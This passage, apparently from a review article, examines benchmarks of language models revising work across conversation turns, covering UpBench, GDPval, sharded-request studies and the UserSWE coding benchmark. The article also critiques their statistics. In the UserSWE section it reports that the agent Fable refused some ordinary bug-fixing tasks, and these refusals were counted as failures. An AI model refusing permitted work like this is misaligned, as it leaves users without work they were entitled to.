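| Writing | 43 | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
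| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |

Completion rose about as much in creative work as in other categories. Averaged over the three models, it rose by 13 points in writing, 14 in translation, 15 in sales and marketing, 12 in data science, 14 in software and roughly 15 in engineering and architecture, the largest category with 91 jobs.

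Individual cells show larger changes, but they are based on very few jobs. Claude's 29-point rise in data science comes from four more completed jobs. Each translation job counts for eight points, so GPT-5's apparent doubling there comes from a single job. Gemini's writing score quadrupled because it went from about two completed jobs to seven.

The three models corrected a larger share of their failures after feedback in technical jobs than in writing. They failed about 99 writing attempts and corrected 16 of them (16%), compared with 13 of about 41 (32%) in software and data science. A comment such as "the script crashes on empty rows" may be easier to act on than one about an article. But the same jobs appear three times in these totals, once per model, and a few different verdicts would close much of the gap.

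The writing category is also a limited measure of creative quality. It consists mostly of content writing, editing and proofreading. The rubric instructions require objective criteria that someone can check in a minute or two, and rule out terms such as "high-quality". Graders must judge only whether the work complies with the contract.

One sample job is to write a 500-word blog post that will bring patients to a doctor's website. The rubric requires a Word file and the keyword "obesity" in certain paragraphs, but has no criterion for whether anyone would want to read the post. It also requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat". The client had promised to supply the topic and keywords later. Unless an attachment contained the title, an agent working from the job post could hardly have guessed it, and a comment supplying it could have turned a fail into a pass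 without improving the article itself.

The rubric for the sample translation job has a similar gap. The client wanted fluent, native Italian, but the rubric has no criterion for fluency or accuracy. It checks things such as the links, file format and word count.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture taste, polish or communication with the client. The writing results therefore show that comments helped agents deliver what the rubric listed, but not whether the articles became better to read, which is the aim of many requests to revise creative work.

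### Would a fresh attempt have worked as well?

The experiment has no control group in which agents retried the same failed jobs without comments. Such retries would also have succeeded on some jobs, because language models give different answers to the same request. Yi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they can't separate the benefit of the comments from that of a second attempt.

The published numbers don't settle whether the expert comments helped. If every job were equally hard and each attempt independent, a fresh attempt would succeed on failed jobs as often as the first attempt did on all jobs, which was about 20% of the time for Gemini and GPT-5. With expert comments, the two models rescued 18.0% and 19.0% of their failed jobs, so under these assumptions the comments added nothing beyond a second try.

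The assumption overestimates how often fresh attempts would succeed, since jobs differ in difficulty and the hard ones are more likely to be among the failures. At the opposite extreme, if an agent always passed or always failed a given job, a fresh attempt would never turn a failure into a pass, and all of the improvement would be due to the comments. The true success rate of fresh attempts must lie between these extremes, but UpBench has no data on how the same agent does on the same job twice without help.

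The curve that Yi and colleagues fitted to Claude's results has no term for feedback. They adapted it from pass@k, which treats attempts as independent, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a useful comment from that of a lucky second try. Its fit isn't evidence that feedback had no effect, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit almost any three results.

In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, retries without feedback produced roughly half the gain that feedback from the best teacher did. If that held here, the comments would account for about six points of Claude's 11.5-point gain. But those experiments used mathematics, programming and puzzles, so the proportion may be different for spreadsheets and blog posts.

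As with the checklist problems, grading errors could inflate the gain, because only failed jobs were graded again. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often two graders agree.

The missing control also matters for the cost of feedback. People Managing People reports that runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the agent alone, and VentureBeat puts each round of feedback at about 20 minutes. Yi and colleagues offer a simple rule for deciding when the extra expense is worthwhile:

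break-even value of a job = extra cost / extra chance of success.

If expert comments cost an average of $10 per job (an invented figure), Claude's gain of 11.5 points makes them worthwhile for jobs worth more than about $87. If a free second attempt without comments would have produced half of that gain, the comments add only 5.7 points, and the job has to be worth about $174. Most jobs in the benchmark paid less than $200, so whether feedback is worth buying for many of them could depend on the result of the missing test, a second attempt without comments.

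A better version would rerun each failed job both from scratch and with the expert's comments, and have graders score the two results without knowing which was which.

Newer models might also need feedback less or use it better. Upwork promised to update the benchmark, but in August 2026 its page still listed only the original dataset and three models. All three now have stronger successors, and Yi and colleagues say their stripped-down agents don't represent systems with more tools. The completion rates are therefore out of date, and no newer measurement of the gain from feedback exists.

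### GDPval and the single deliverable

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known test of professional work, grades only the first deliverable. It contains 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For a subset of 220, experts compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the human's or better.

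GDPval's standard is harder than UpBench's in one respect, because the experts could consider style and appearance as well as correctness. But the model gets only one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their tasks as "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive", and add that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of revising a legal brief after a client's feedback, which GDPval can't capture. The same page reports that models finish the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but that these figures leave out human oversight and iteration.

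A model can revise its work a lot before submitting a single deliverable. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, the share of runs in which it inspected its deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate against the human professionals rose by five percentage points. A user would probably have asked for some of these corrections in a second round, so better initial instructions can make some refinement requests unnecessary, at least when the fault is visible to anyone who opens the file.

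Patwardhan and colleagues consider repeated attempts when they estimate costs. In one scenario, an expert asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, asks for another. After a set number of failures, the expert does the job alone. The expert never tells the model what was wrong, so the scenario covers fresh attempts without feedback, the reverse of UpBench's design. For their main comparison, they also ran each model three times on every task. Those runs could show how often a fresh attempt succeeds after a failed one. UpBench needs that kind of figure, but these runs used different tasks and a different standard.

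In September 2025, OpenAI promised future versions of GDPval with more interaction, but it doesn't seem to have released one. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, still uses GDPval to compare gains in model performance with growth in business use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes the benchmark's tasks as self-contained. It reports a correlation of 0.34 between the performance gains and the growth in use across 19 types of department. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast use but miss some of what drives it. Client feedback could be one of the missing factors, but a correlation across 19 types of department can't show whether it is.

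Outside versions haven't added client feedback either. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs the 220 public GDPval tasks once per model and has a panel of language models compare the results. Its newer benchmark, AA-Briefcase, imitates business projects that last several weeks. An agent may take up to 500 "turns" on a task, but these are its own steps, such as running code, and no user replies. The agent also starts each task without its own earlier submissions. Later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work, the same for every model, so an agent's earlier mistakes don't carry over.

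## The same request given at once and in pieces

In the revision tests described so far, the model usually saw the whole task at the start and was later told where its answer fell short. But many users start with an underspecified request, like the one for the wedding speech. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform in this situation by giving them the same benchmark questions both complete in one message and spread over several rounds.

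### One question in five pieces

One of the questions comes from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He loses eight an hour and gains 12, so he needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues cut this question into five pieces:

1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready.
2. He is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
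3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the goal, and each of the others adds one detail. A simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) has all five pieces and reveals at most one per round, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rephrasing it. If the model asks how fast Jay works, the user can reply with the third piece. The model isn't told that more details will follow. If it answers after four pieces, it will probably say three hours, and then has to change its answer when the last piece mentions the melting.

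The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of pieces. The model can therefore make several attempts in a conversation but only one when it gets the complete request, which should give it an advantage in the conversation.

Splitting a question into pieces could also damage it, so Laban and colleagues added a control that puts all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. With the list, models averaged 95.1% of their score on the original wording. The list and the conversation contain the same facts, so most of the remaining loss must come from spreading those facts over several rounds. The researchers also read 200 of the simulated conversations and found that mistakes by the simulated user or the marking software disadvantaged the model in about 2% of them.

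### Fifteen models on six tasks

The experiment covered 600 questions and 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every question ten times in each version, which made more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's scores show the pattern:

| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
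| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those on the complete request. Laban and colleagues also say that scores fell from about 90% to 65%, but those figures can't be averages over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55 on captions or 32 on summaries even with the complete request.

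Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The ranking therefore changed little. By a simple average of the six scores, the same three models ranked highest whether requests were given complete or in pieces, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to third when they were given in pieces.

In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues split 31 questions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two pieces.

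Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, both models translated it about as well as when they got it all at once. A new sentence hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. A wedding speech is probably more like the snowball problem, since a request for a different tone can affect every line.

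### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Each model answered every question ten times, so Laban and colleagues could also measure how much its scores varied. They define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model scores on a good attempt, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They calculate both for each question, then average them across questions.

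Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of their runs on ten questions. One always solves the same six questions and never the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is zero. The other solves each question in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

When models received a request in pieces rather than all at once, their aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. A good run and a bad run on the same question differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

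However, this split depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. On those, a question that a model solves in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude and unreliability as one it solves in eight. If a model went from solving a question every time to solving it twice in ten runs, its aptitude wouldn't change. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the questions at least occasionally. The average score is more useful to someone having a single conversation.

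At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much more consistent on complete requests, but their unreliability in conversation stayed at around 30 points. A one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Early guesses, old answers and long replies

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts and found that models often answered before they had enough information. On code and arithmetic, conversations in which the first full answer came within the first fifth of the rounds scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer straight away. The timing wasn't randomly assigned, though, so some of the difference may come from the questions, since models may answer soonest when a question looks complete but isn't.

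Models also seemed to patch their earlier wrong answers instead of starting again, and so to keep parts based on guesses the user had since contradicted. Their programs, queries and summaries got longer with each new attempt, and the last versions were 20–300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.

On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies also scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. On database queries, for example, the shortest scored 43.8 and the longest 31.3. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later mistakes for what the user said. But a model may also write longer replies because it is already doing badly on the task.

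A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece in a single message and the model got one more try. These are GPT-4o's results on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| What GPT-4o received | Solved |
|---|---|
| One piece per round | 59.1% |
| One piece per round, then all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6% |
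| All pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 90.9% |

In the last two rows, the final message contains the same facts, so the 14-point difference must come from the conversation before it. Since the user's part of that conversation was accurate, the likely cause is what GPT-4o had written. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message.

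### The same questions on newer models

These models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the questions, from the four right-or-wrong tasks, in a benchmark called Intent-Eval. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with complete requests and 55.4% in pieces, a relative loss of 40%. The overall figure has thus hardly moved, but the tasks now differ a great deal:

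| Task | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 87% → 75% | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% |
| Arithmetic | 94% → 64% | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% |
| Tool calls | 95% → 46% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% |
| Database queries | 91% → 39% | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% |

On code, three of the eight models lost three points or less. Chen and colleagues think recent work on coding assistants, which people use in long conversations, may have helped.

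The database results look odd because five of the eight models, ranging from an open model with 26 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks when the requests came in pieces. Such similar scores would be surprising if each model were getting lost in its own way. Something in the setup may have made many of the other tasks nearly impossible. The tool-call results are also odd, because Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eight overall with complete requests, did best when they came in pieces. Chen and colleagues didn't test the pieces together in one message, so their results can't show whether the wording contributed.

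Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found much smaller losses on arithmetic and database queries in a test where the user holds back some details and reveals them over two further rounds. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on GSM8K and from 80% to 76% on database queries, while GPT-5.1 lost one point on GSM8K and none on database queries. These conversations had only three rounds, whereas Laban and colleagues split each question into as many pieces as they could. Newer models may cope well with a couple of late details and still struggle when the facts arrive one at a time. Both situations matter because earlier research cited by Laban and colleagues found that slightly and severely incomplete requests were about equally common in real chats.

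### When the user has second thoughts

Users also change requirements they have already stated. Chen and colleagues studied this with problems such as one about a chef who buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, where the answer is $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead, which would lower the answer to $150, and then either drops the idea or adopts it. In another version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags without changing anything.

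Chen and colleagues also wrote single-message versions of these exchanges. They allow a comparison between the effect of changing one's mind and the effect of having a conversation. The table gives average accuracy for the eight models:

| Version | One message | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Two questions added, nothing changed | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change suggested, then rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
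| Change suggested, then accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Changed task stated directly | 90.9% | not tested |

Models solved 90.9% of the changed tasks when the request stated the new requirement directly, so the changes themselves added little difficulty. A rejected suggestion lowered scores about as much in one message (7.5 points) as in a conversation (8.1 points). Confusion about which requirement still applies therefore occurs in single messages too, and it adds to the much larger loss from spreading the task over several rounds.

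Chen and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model succeeded on the original task but failed when the conversation included a rejected suggestion. In 60% of them, the final answer still contained the rejected content. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90, so it calculated the difference in their earnings as $8 instead of $6.

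In a test of four models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four extra messages asking for clarification lowered it by eight. This may matter for creative work, where people often try several titles or endings before choosing one. But each task in the experiment had only one correct answer, whereas a writer may be glad to see a rejected idea come back in another form.

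Tack and colleagues extended the idea by letting the user reveal details, correct them or switch to a related task. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. The researchers started with an existing benchmark question and worked backwards, inventing earlier tasks and details for the user to replace. The last message always leads to the original question, so the benchmark's own answer check still works.

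They tested nine models on arithmetic, database queries, search and software repair. With two changes of each kind, every model lost between 15 and 22 points on arithmetic. For GPT-5.5 they also tested each kind of change separately:

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
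| Details corrected | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three kinds | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Of the three kinds of change, correcting a detail is the most like a refinement request, and it lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four points. Switching tasks lowered the arithmetic and database scores the most, but a switch starts a new task. The full drop from 99% to 80.5% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 revises its work. Some cells are also quite uncertain. The software column is based on 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points. In search, late details alone lowered the score more than all three kinds of change together, which would be odd if the effect were real.

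The software results are a poor basis for ranking models. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, mainly because it used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per round. Tack and colleagues allowed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 twice as many because those models reached the limit more often. DeepSeek's score stayed at 76%, but it might not have done so with the smaller allowance.

Performance partly recovers when the program restates the user's current requirements in every round. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received the complete request at once. So about two-thirds of the loss seems to come from losing track of the request, and the rest from working with a conversation full of outdated material.

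### Do a model's own replies help or hurt?

In all these experiments, the model has to gather scattered requirements and also deal with its own earlier replies. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) removed the need to gather requirements by placing self-contained requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, at the end of conversations on related topics. Each model answered each request both in the conversation and on its own, and GPT-4.1 chose the better reply.

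If the conversation made no difference, replies written within it would win half the time. They won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 42.0% for GPT-4.1, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. The small Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. Most models write somewhat worse replies after an exchange on a related topic, even when the request is complete. A win rate doesn't show how much worse, since a judge may prefer one reply for a minor reason.

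The earlier replies in these conversations came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, not from the model under test. Graf and colleagues did this so that every model would face the same conversation, but the result therefore can't show the effect of a model's own mistakes. They also compared each model with a fixed set of GPT-4 replies. In that comparison, the ranking of ten models in conversation was the same as on AlpacaEval, except that two pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

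Too little training on conversations may explain part of the gap. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 additional conversations, its win rate against its own standalone replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied 350 real conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, a similar collection. Four models each answered the users' messages twice, once with the full conversation and once with a placeholder replacing each earlier reply. GPT-5 compared the results.

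GPT-5 classified 36.4% of messages after the first as new requests that made sense on their own, and for these the earlier replies made little difference. The earlier replies usually helped on follow-ups, where GPT-5.2's answers without them won only about 30% of the comparisons. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full, or better, perhaps because the model was less likely to repeat itself.

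The old replies also caused errors. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies, and it found that material carried over from an earlier reply had harmed 14% of them. In one conversation, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. GPT-5.2 kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. In another, a user added a new location to a story and GPT-5.2 confused it with an old one.

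To check whether the length of the conversation caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 errors they retested disappeared. This counts against length as the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed because the replacement also removed any earlier mistakes the model could have carried over.

Huang and colleagues also tested the arithmetic problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. Removing the models' earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. A larger test suggests that the average benefit is small. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all six tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average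 of 2.7 points out of 100.

In a subset of these conversations, replacing each of the assistant's replies with "Acknowledged" produced a gain of 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length produced a gain of 6.8. The benefit therefore doesn't come from having less to read. But most of the loss remained, so models also have trouble combining requirements from several messages, even without wrong answers in between. These replies are also unnatural, which may itself confuse a model.

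Some effects were much larger than the average. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete request, and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the result. Most of the edits changed nothing, however. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve, and some reruns may have succeeded by luck.

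Deleting the model's earlier replies makes it harder for a user to revise a text, because the model can't see its last draft. If the user asks for a warmer opening to a speech, the model can still write one, but the rest of the speech will change too. The user may have liked the rest as it was, and a judge that compares two replies for general quality can easily overlook this.

### How much of this is refinement?

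Cutting up a benchmark question differs from refining a draft because the simulated user in the original experiment can answer a question but never comments on the model's work. If the model's answer is three hours, the user mentions the melting without objecting that three hours is too short. In the wedding speech, by contrast, several requests came from reading the previous draft. Such comments fixed most failures in the experiments on guided refinement.

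Laban and colleagues argue that their results, which come from simulated users, probably understate the problem, because real users misunderstand things, get frustrated and sometimes never supply the missing detail. This is possible, but real users can also notice a wrong assumption in the first draft and correct it before the model builds on it.

The later studies answer only part of the objection. Tack and colleagues and Chen and colleagues include corrections and changes of mind, but they decide on these before the conversation starts, so the corrections don't depend on what the model writes. The requests in the experiment by Graf and colleagues don't refine anything. Huang and colleagues come closest, because they use messages from real people, and about 30% of the messages after the first gave feedback on an earlier reply. But those people were reacting to the original chatbot, not the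 model being tested. The study also has no complete versions of the requests for comparison, so it can show that old replies cause errors but not how much worse the results are when users explain a task gradually.

We also don't know how far the results apply to creative work. Laban and colleagues left it out because it is hard to score, and the later studies that reveal a request gradually or change it also use analytical benchmark questions. The real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied do include creative writing. The mixed-up location in the story shows that old replies can cause errors in fiction, but not how often they do.

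Still, a score on complete requests can overstate how well a model does when people explain a task bit by bit. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95% on arithmetic problems given all at once, or about one wrong answer in 20, but it got about one in three wrong when the same problems came in pieces. The difference would be smaller for code, and it might be negligible for a request with only one or two late details.

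Users who already know what they want can avoid much of this loss by putting all their requirements in one message. This helps people less if they work out what they want by reading drafts, since they can't write the complete request until they have seen a few.

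## Fixing software with a user: rankings that change with the number of rounds

When researchers split a benchmark question into pieces, the simulated user soon has nothing left to add, but someone with a bug in a program can keep sending messages until the program works. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven coding agents in this situation. The agent that had fixed the most after one round was no longer first after eight.

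The team, mainly from the Chinese company Tencent, built 72 tasks from 42 code repositories. Fifty tasks contain one issue, usually a bug, and come from existing single-round benchmarks. The other 22 contain two linked issues, and the user mentions the second only after the agent has fixed the first. The agent gets up to five rounds for single-issue tasks and up to eight for two-issue tasks.

### How a session runs

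In one task, the user complains that a generated date can't be saved as JSON and suggests an option that returns text. The agent adds an option that returns the date in one fixed format, but the tests still fail. The user then asks for a choice of format. The agent adds this under a name it chose itself, and the tests fail again. In the third round, the user reports that the program still rejects calls that use the name "pattern". The agent adds support for that name, and every test passes. The repository already used "pattern" elsewhere, so a very careful agent might have guessed the name earlier.

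Every agent receives the same opening request. After that, the simulated user can draw only on a fixed pool of facts that the researchers prepared for each task. The pool contains a clear and a vague description of the symptom, a correct and a wrong idea about the cause, and the same four items for any second issue. If the agent asks a question, the user answers it. Otherwise the user raises the most serious visible failure first, then missing behaviour in the main workflow, then minor cases. The user never mentions the tests or explains how to write the fix.

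The user's wording depends on a *persona*, a way of talking that can change from round to round. There are eight personas, because the user describes the symptom either clearly or vaguely and offers no cause, the correct cause, a mistaken cause that the agent can argue them out of, or one that they give up only when shown evidence. Suppose exported dates come out a day early because the program converts the time zone twice. A clear user with the correct cause reports the early dates and wonders whether the time zone is being converted twice. A vague and stubborn user complains that the export looks off and blames the template.

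To make the personas realistic, Wu and colleagues analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, of which 13,530 changed code. In those, 53% of users opened with a clear symptom and no cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and the correct cause. They also measured how users moved between personas and drew a sequence of personas for each task in advance, so that all eleven agents faced the same sequence.

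Tests run after every round. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the agent fixes the issue, while others already pass and must keep passing. One language model writes the verdict and the user's next message, and a second model from another company checks both and can rewrite them.

Sometimes working code fails the tests, for example because the agent named a function differently than the original fix did. The first model can then propose a rewritten test, which counts only if the agent's code passes it, the original code fails it and the second model approves it. Based on the reported rates, this happened about 65 times in 792 sessions.

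### Success by round

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two, four and eight rounds by the four leading agents:

| Agent | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | Length-discounted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
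| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |

Fable leads after one round and Opus after two. GPT-6-Astra, ninth of the eleven agents after one round, is first after eight.

The last column gives less credit for slower fixes. If K is the round budget and k the number of rounds the agent used, the *length-discounted pass rate* of one task is

(K + 1 − k) / K if the agent solves it, and 0 otherwise.

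A task solved in round 2 of 5 scores (5 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. Solving it in the first round scores 1, and solving it in the fifth scores 0.2. A round in which the agent changes no code counts as half a round. An agent that asks a question first and fixes the bug in its next reply has used 1.5 rounds and scores 0.9, so asking a question lowers the score less than a failed fix does.

Apart from these half rounds, the score is the average of the success rates within one round, two rounds and so on up to the budget. The task solved in round 2 of 5 counts as a success at four of the five possible budgets, which again gives 0.8. Opus comes first on this measure because its success rate rises early and stays high. A user who doesn't mind a few extra messages would care more about the eight-round column, where Opus and Grok are level.

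The agents also differ in how quickly they recover. Of the tasks still unsolved after round one, Opus finished 43% in round two, GPT-6-Astra 30% and Fable 22%. These percentages measure the repair rate in the formula introduced at the start, although some of the unsolved tasks were two-issue tasks that no agent could have finished before round two. In Yen and colleagues' revision experiments, models with about the same success after five attempts also sometimes made their gains at different points. Gemini 3 Flash made most of its gains on the first retry.

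### Do the rankings really change?

At eight rounds, GPT-6-Astra solved 59 of the 72 tasks, Opus and Grok 58 each, and Fable 55. The lead is one task, or 1.4 percentage points, so a different decision about one rewritten test could have produced a tie.

The two-issue tasks also favour later rounds by design, because no agent can finish one in the first round. This caps the first-round score at 69.4%. Fable's first-round score of 31.9% represents 23 tasks, or 46% of the 50 that an agent could have solved in one round. The equivalent figure for GPT-6-Astra is 18%. Only the two-issue tasks continue past round five. By the end of that round, Opus had solved 57 tasks, GPT-6-Astra 56, Grok 55 and Fable 54. GPT-6-Astra and Grok then finished three more each, and Opus and Fable one each, so GPT-6-Astra took the lead entirely because of these few two-issue tasks.

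Fable also refused some tasks, and Wu and colleagues counted the refusals as failures without reporting how many there were. Counting them as failures is reasonable from the user's point of view, because the bug remains, but a refusal doesn't show whether the agent makes good use of feedback. If Fable refused four tasks that it would otherwise have solved, the refusals kept it from tying for first place.

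The published confidence intervals cover only the length-discounted pass rate. They run from 0.553 to 0.722 for Opus and from 0.481 to 0.639 for GPT-6-Astra, and the intervals for Fable and Grok overlap with both. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because all the agents worked on the same tasks, so Wu and colleagues also compared the agents task by task. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant differences in 17 of the 55 pairs on the length-discounted rate, but in only five pairs on first-round success and five on final success.

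They don't name the pairs, but the scores narrow down the possibilities:

- Fable solved 14 more tasks than GPT-6-Astra in round one. This is the third-largest of the 55 first-round gaps, so it is probably among the five significant ones.
- Fable's first-round lead over Opus is five tasks. Even if Fable solved everything that Opus did plus five more, a simple sign test would give p = 0.06.
- GPT-6-Astra's final lead over Fable is four tasks, for which the same test gives p = 0.125 at best.
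- The five largest final gaps all involve Kimi K3, which came last with 41 tasks, so the five significant final differences are probably those.
- On the length-discounted rate, more than 20 pairs are further apart than Opus and GPT-6-Astra, so the order of the four leaders is probably not significant there either.

Opus's seven-task lead over Fable at round two is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues didn't test it for statistical significance, which depends on how many tasks both agents solved.

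None of the reversals among the four leaders is therefore well established in both the first and final rounds. There is much better evidence that Fable had a big first-round lead over GPT-6-Astra and that this lead was gone by round eight. For someone choosing an agent, that may matter as much as a true reversal, because Fable was also the most expensive, at an average of 711 yuan per task, compared with 264 for GPT-6-Astra and 170 for Opus. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash solved only 18.1% of tasks in the first round but finished with 55 solved, as many as Fable, at an average cost of about four yuan.

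### Complete requests and gradual ones

Wu and colleagues also ran the four leaders on 42 tasks from ordinary single-round benchmarks. Fable solved 78.6%, Opus 64.3%, GPT-6-Astra 61.9% and Grok 59.5%. Someone who relied on these scores would choose Fable, which also did best in round one of UserSWE but ranked last of the four after eight rounds. The tasks are different, though, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the tasks.

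First-round success in UserSWE also differs slightly from the usual first-response score, because a session may begin with a vague complaint, such as that the export looks off. Average success across the eleven agents rose from 18% after one round to 72% at the end. Part of that rise must come from the user supplying details missing from the opening message, as with "pattern".

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gave twelve models the requirements of each task gradually. With corrective feedback, 59.5% of requirements passed on the first response after the user disclosed them, 5.6% passed after a revision, and 25.3% never passed. The rest were already satisfied or missing from the record. Feedback thus helped models fix only about 18% of the observed failures on requirements they already knew, far less than the rise in UserSWE would suggest. The tasks and feedback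 differ, but the result fits the idea that many of UserSWE's later successes come from new information rather than from agents correcting their own mistakes.

More rounds can also go with much worse results, depending on the comparison. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, took 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks and ran each in two ways. In the single-round version, the agent received the complete instructions. In the other, a simulated user gave a short, vague overview, inspected the agent's code and added requirements one at a time. The same tests marked the final code in both versions:

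| Model | Complete request | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

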